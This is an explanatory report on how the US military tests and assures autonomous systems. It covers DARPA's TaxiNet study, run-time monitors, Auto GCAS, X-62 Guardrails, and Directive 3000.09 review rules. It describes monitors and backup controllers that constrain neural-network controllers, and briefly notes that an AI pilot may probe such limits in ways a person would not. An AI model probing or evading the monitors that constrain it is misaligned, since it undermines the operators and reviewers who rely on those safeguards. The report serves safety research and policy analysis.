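Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 percent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing did not intend to deploy. Many runs began at awkward angles or in bad weather, so the rate does not predict how often TaxiNet would fail in ordinary taxiing. More fundamentally, this kind of search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. The researchers also trained and tested the new networks in the same simulator, so any flaw in its images would affect both training and testing.

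The study addressed the problem of a component whose behavior nobody wrote down. Because the network did not learn during operation, the study did not address systems that change after testing, a problem DARPA had given as a main reason for the program.

Other teams worked on what to do when the network fails anyway. Collins Aerospace, with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, added monitors to Boeing's taxiing platform, simulated a defect in the learning component, and showed that the monitors intervened. According to DARPA, in a live exercise with a small aircraft, the software detected and steered around an obstacle, and stopped the aircraft when it detected that someone had obscured the camera feed.

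### The end of the program and its tools

The program's exact end date is unclear. Neema's schedule ran from spring 2018 to spring 2022, with a final demonstration in 2022. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a notice that the Pentagon's operational test office posted on May 9 of that year, still described the program in the present tense and named William Martin as its lead.

DARPA does not seem to have published results for the last phase as it did for the first. However, *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a paper on a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with run-time assurance. The cited paper's first author, Darren Cofer, led the Collins work, and two of the Boeing researchers from the TaxiNet study are co-authors. The teams had apparently progressed from taxiing to flying, but how well the test went is not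 clear from the paper's title.

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists the program's products, including a competition for neural network verification tools and a toolbox released through a website for researchers. DARPA also planned a release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. DARPA's program page still directs readers to the tools portal.

Researchers have kept using the examples. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) used TaxiNet as a test case, and Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, counted neural-network taxiing among the successes of run-time assurance. This is evidence of influence on research in 2026, but it does not establish that any military program office uses the toolbox.

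DARPA has since taken a different approach with its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program, which asked for systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works through explicit facts and rules. The program's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task," according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program*. That ability is difficult to verify because verification checks a system against a specification.

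### Run-time assurance in the Air Force

Bornstein listed Matthew Clark of the Air Force Research Laboratory as a co-leader of the Autonomy Community of Interest's testing and verification area. Clark was also first author of a study of run-time assurance. One of his co-authors, Xenofon Koutsoukos, later helped lead Vanderbilt's work for DARPA, so at least some ideas passed between the laboratory and DARPA through the same people.

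With run-time assurance, a vehicle's main controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as engineers can verify the monitor and the simpler backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), verification methods have historically arrived years or decades after the control methods they check. A monitor lets engineers use a new controller in the meantime.

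A hypothetical ground vehicle is driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 meters. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 5 meters before it starts to slow. The backup must therefore take over at least 30 meters from the wall, whatever the main controller commands.

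Now suppose the distance sensor reads 3 meters too long. The backup takes over when the sensor reads 30 meters, but the wall is only 27 meters away. After the delay, the vehicle has 22 meters left for braking, and it hits the wall at about 3.5 meters per second even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 3 meters, they can move the switching point to 33 meters. If the sensor sometimes fails to detect the wall at all, no fixed margin will help, and the vehicle needs a second way of sensing it.

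The Air Force has used this general idea to protect pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back. According to Air University, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the Air Force Test Center and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which had saved four pilots by an early count.

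*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) described three design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. One reason to put avoiding collisions last is that pilots can turn the system off, and it cannot save anyone while it is off.

The designers therefore measured how late the system had to step in for pilots not to resent it. Pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The "nuisance budget" was the time between the pilot's comfort limit and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would clear the ground. If this budget were 1.5 seconds, for example, the system would have to start its recovery within that window, despite any errors in its terrain map or its estimate of the aircraft's position.

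Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability, a display that showed when it was about to act, and a familiar recovery maneuver also helped. A possible drawback was that pilots could use the display to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Interviews like these can explain why pilots leave the system on, but flight tests and its record in service are needed to judge whether it deserves their trust.

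Lachance (2015) reported in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which manages the service's basic research, funded the original study from 2012 to 2014. Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, led it in collaboration with NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance researchers then used Ho's questions in a four-year field study of operational pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported on the first year, in which they interviewed F-16 pilots, in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The test pilot paper lists an applied research account, so this work moved from basic to applied funding within a few years, although it carried over knowledge about pilots' trust rather than a method for verifying software.

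### Guardrails on the X-62

Auto GCAS takes over completely from the pilot, but Singletary and colleagues wanted a system that would limit the pilot more gradually. They tested it on the X-62, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for autonomy experiments. An AFOSR test and evaluation grant paid for the research, and the Air Force Test Pilot School collaborated on the flights. The Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* reports that the school's research division manages the aircraft.

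A jet cannot stop in midair, so the backup for Guardrails is a level turn away from the boundary. The radius of the turn is the square of the speed divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. At 200 meters per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometers. A jet flying straight at a boundary would have to begin turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

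Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup maneuver now, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share, λ, is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. In a hypothetical case, the pilot commands a roll toward the boundary at 20 degrees per second, and the backup commands a roll away from it at 10 degrees per second. With λ at 0.05, the aircraft still rolls toward the boundary at 18.5 degrees per second, but with λ at 0.9 it rolls away at 7 degrees per second.

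Singletary and colleagues proved that this mixture keeps the modeled aircraft within its limits if the backup maneuver works as they assume. The model represents the jet as a single point and leaves out wind.

In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test points and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-forces. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside its permitted airspace. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because its response to commands was more complicated than the model. It also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

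The flights are impressive evidence for a method that other researchers had studied for fixed-wing aircraft only in theory and simulation. But there were few of them, and Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops the technology commercially, so independent tests would be valuable.

The flights also did not show how Guardrails would handle an AI pilot, which may probe the limits in ways that a person would not. 3Laws and the Test Pilot School began work on that in simulation in July 2025, according to Aerospace America. The school did fly AI agents on the X-62 in April 2026, but to test their capability. The agents used live infrared data to steer the aircraft toward an airborne target, Kohler reported for the 412th Test Wing.

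### The Army's robots

The Army's best-known autonomy programs have also focused mainly on capability. Bornstein described its Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance as research on perception, learning, movement, handling objects and working with soldiers. By 2015 the researchers had software that labeled objects and behaviors, and had installed an early version of their architecture on a small commercial robot. They also planned live experiments to check their simulations, which is useful for assurance.

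The later Scalable, Adaptive and Resilient Autonomy program is more explicitly applied, and the laboratory's 2024 call for proposals, Army Research Laboratory's *Scalable Adaptive Resilient Autonomy (SARA)*, excluded basic research. Earlier rounds covered fast off-road planning, dense forest and long distances, while the 2024 round covered lost communications and difficult terrain. The laboratory funds small initial projects, can extend them for up to three years, and has the winners run their software on its own robots at a site in Maryland.

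One of the program's five stated needs is better methods for testing autonomous systems. But the measures for whole robots, such as speed, terrain difficulty, and distance traveled between human interventions, provide little information about rare, dangerous failures. If a robot drives 300 kilometers without such a failure, standard statistics can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about one per 100 kilometers. In some experiments, the laboratory also asks for the reasons behind interventions, which could be more useful for assurance than the number of interventions.

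DARPA's RACER program also focused on driving off-road at speed. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* described the program as nearing completion after four years of experiments with Army and Marine Corps units.

The Army worked more directly on assurance as a partner in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Its Ground Vehicle Systems Center and HRL Laboratories used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, with a neural network that sorted laser measurements into ground and everything else so that the vehicle could steer around obstacles. HRL's researchers searched for situations in which the network would be unsafe to use, confirmed them in simulation, and wrote safety proofs that a computer could check. A monitor on the vehicle measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from the mathematical model behind the proofs. DARPA reported that the network clearly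 outperformed an existing system, but did not say how often the network mistook an obstacle for ground.

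## Directive 3000.09 and the evidence it requires

Researchers at DARPA, the Air Force and the Army produce evidence about autonomous systems, but senior Pentagon officials decide under Directive 3000.09 whether that evidence is good enough to put a weapon that chooses its own targets into service. The latest published version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012.

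The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that an operator can watch and override still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks picked by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

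The directive covers both kinds. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover docking boats or taxiing aircraft, and it probably does not cover software that only recommends targets to a planning staff, although errors in that software can also kill people.

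### A hypothetical armed boat

Suppose the Navy has an unmanned patrol boat and is considering several versions of it.

| Version of the boat | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only cameras | Outside the directive | No |
| Fires at vessels that a sailor has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones that attack it, while a sailor can intervene | Supervised defense of an unmanned vessel | No |
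| Jams enemy radars on its own | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Searches an area and fires at any missile boat of an enemy class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The three armed or jamming versions exempt from review and approval by senior officials still need verification and validation, test and evaluation, and a legal review. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people.

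The version that hunts missile boats needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. For major programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product. For other programs, it starts after a preliminary design review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
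| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual interfaces, training and doctrine |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| V&V and T&E | Plans to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
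| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, officials also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that it keeps each engagement within the time and area that commanders intend. Suppose the boat may attack for six hours inside a square 20 kilometers on a side. If it cannot finish an engagement within those limits, it has to break off or ask an operator. A run-time monitor could enforce both limits fairly easily, because time and position are easy to measure unless the navigation signal is jammed. Building a monitor that can tell a missile boat from a fishing boat would be much harder.

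The test plan has to meet a "sufficient standard" that reflects the consequences of attacking the wrong target, but the directive gives no number. To show with 95 percent confidence, for example, that the boat will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the fishing boats it meets, the Navy would need about 3,000 representative encounters without an error, or 300 days of trials at 10 encounters a day. But if the boat meets 50 fishing boats a day on patrol, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean attacking one every 20 days on average.

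At a rate of 1 in a million, there would be an average of one attack about every 55 years, but the trials would take more than 800 years. The officials would have to rely partly on simulation, or on proofs about parts of the system. The directive has no rules for weighing such evidence against trials at sea.

Testing continues after approval. The Navy would have to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that require more tests, and check that software changes had not damaged critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "returning to port," and for changes in how the boat moves between states. A table of possible moves between five states has 25 entries, and adding a sixth state, for waiting while out of radio contact, adds 11 more.

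This approach suits handwritten software, but retraining a neural network may change how the boat recognizes vessels in every state, even if the states themselves stay the same. As in the taxiing experiments, fixing one weakness may create others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), changes that result from machine learning also require new tests. A boat that learned on every patrol would then need testing after every patrol. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. If retraining takes a day and a full set of tests takes a month, commanders in a war will want to skip the tests.

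A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can require a new senior review. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who take part. The waiver does not cover the separate section on V&V and T&E, so the Navy would still have to test a boat that it rushed into a war, but the senior officials would not have to examine the results first.

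### Responsibility for new test methods

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new methods of verification and validation and of test and evaluation, and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Such a threshold could determine whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough for the boat, but the directive doesn't contain one.

Directive 3000.09 does not prescribe a technical method, such as mathematical proof, run-time assurance or an assurance case. For software changes, it calls for the "best-available DoD means and methods" and for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. This wording allows the department to adopt better methods as researchers develop them, but it also makes a weak method acceptable if the department has nothing better. The value of the rule therefore depends heavily on research that the directive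 does not fund.

The division of approvals weakens the connection. The under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for better test methods, approves formal development, when the evidence on testing is still a plan. Once there are test results to judge, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve the weapon instead. The research and engineering office still evaluates developmental testing and has a representative on the working group that supports both reviews.

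The senior review also comes late. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Even advanced projects such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter were still in that phase then. ONR's Science of Autonomy program can therefore fund a new way to coordinate a swarm without first showing that anyone could verify a weapon that used it. By Milestone B, designers may already have chosen an architecture that is very hard to verify. Bornstein had wanted evidence to accumulate from early research onward, but the directive does not require researchers to collect it.

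One useful safeguard is that the directive counts a prototype's operational use as fielding, whatever route the prototype took through the acquisition system. If the military wanted to send an experimental autonomous weapon to war, as it did with other unmanned prototypes in Iraq and Afghanistan, it would need the second approval or a waiver.

### Changes from 2012 to 2023

The 2023 revision kept the basic procedure, but several changes affect the evidence a weapon needs or when it needs senior approval. A Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change," according to the Department of Defense. The earlier wording in this table comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

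| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles must not select new targets | No explicit rule |
| Supervised defense without senior review | Bases and crewed vehicles | Also unmanned vehicles, and bases defended by networked weapons located elsewhere |
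| Urgent waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Thresholds of risk and reliability | No provision | Under secretary for research and engineering oversees them |

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure." The new wording is a more accurate description of what tests can show. Three thousand encounters without an error justify some confidence in the boat, but they don't ensure that it will handle the next one correctly. The problem is that the directive lets officials decide what "sufficient" means and does not require them to publish their reasons. The change is also incomplete, since the 2023 section on testing still opens with "to ensure."

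Human Rights Watch raised a similar problem with the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Neither version of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control." At a briefing for advocacy groups that January, an unnamed official said the department made the change for technical accuracy, because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

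Another objection concerned the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 directive referred to force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, while the 2023 version refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording would leave out indirect harm, for example if the boat sank a missile boat and the explosion set fire to a ferry. The official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The 2023 text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers part of the objection.

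The wider exemptions may matter more in practice. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. The Navy could send the self-defending version of the boat close to an enemy port, where it would face many threats.

Breaking Defense also concluded that a networked defensive weapon could keep firing after its remote supervisor lost contact. The directive is less clear, because it exempts only weapons designed to let an operator intervene and does not explain what should happen if the link fails.

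Human Rights Watch does not think better procedures would be enough, and wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Pentagon officials defend the directive as a way to enable responsible development. A spokesperson said in September 2023 that it was designed to let the department develop and field autonomous weapons, if it needed them, "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law," according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

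Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new flowchart and working group would make approval easier, since program managers would know which requirements they had to meet. Clearer requirements are an advantage if the tests are good, but they do not address the objection that some weapons should be banned however well they perform in tests.

### What is known about reviewed weapons

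In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible because the automatic modes of missile defenses such as Patriot and Aegis are exempt from the review.

Officials became less forthcoming after the revision. In August 2023, a senior department expert told DefenseScoop that the review process had started but its details were classified. The next month, a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as still largely unforthcoming in June 2026. The public record therefore does not show which weapons passed or failed, what error rates officials accepted, or whether they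 relied on any of the methods from DARPA or the service laboratories.

Congress may know more, because a law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The legal text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its rationale and expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex.

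### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, while requiring rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside intended operating conditions. For the patrol boat, that would mean gathering evidence of how it performs in seas and against enemy tactics it wasn't designed for.

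The memorandum also directed agencies to prioritize research on these four properties. It set an October 3 deadline for standard methods of testing and verifying AI for national security, and assigned them to the director of national intelligence and to the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency. The 2023 directive had made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for new test methods for autonomous weapons, so the two efforts will need some coordination.

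A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed V&V and T&E. His six questions covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, and harm to civilians and allies, but not the test methods or reliability thresholds the department would use. He had no reply when he spoke to reporters the following week, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

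The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the 2023 directive requires a person to judge when and how to use a weapon, but the weapon can then operate autonomously. The version of the boat that hunts missile boats would be eligible for approval on those terms. A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop," but the 2023 text does not require this. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision, was not especially worried about a new one, because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. He did want Congress to protect human decisions about force in law.

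The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a draft defense bill that would do some of this. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reported that it would also make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Those records could help show whether the tests had predicted how weapons behaved in service.

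The department and the AI company Anthropic also disagreed over who should judge reliability. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models were not reliable enough to power them. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. As of April, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department was not publicly known to be using any company's most advanced models inside autonomous weapons.

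The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to field more unmanned systems. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The near-term milestones Vincent describes cover guidance to the forces, robotics careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

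No published revision of Directive 3000.09 had been found by early December 2026, three months after the president's deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The department may have completed an update without releasing it. By law, the secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made.
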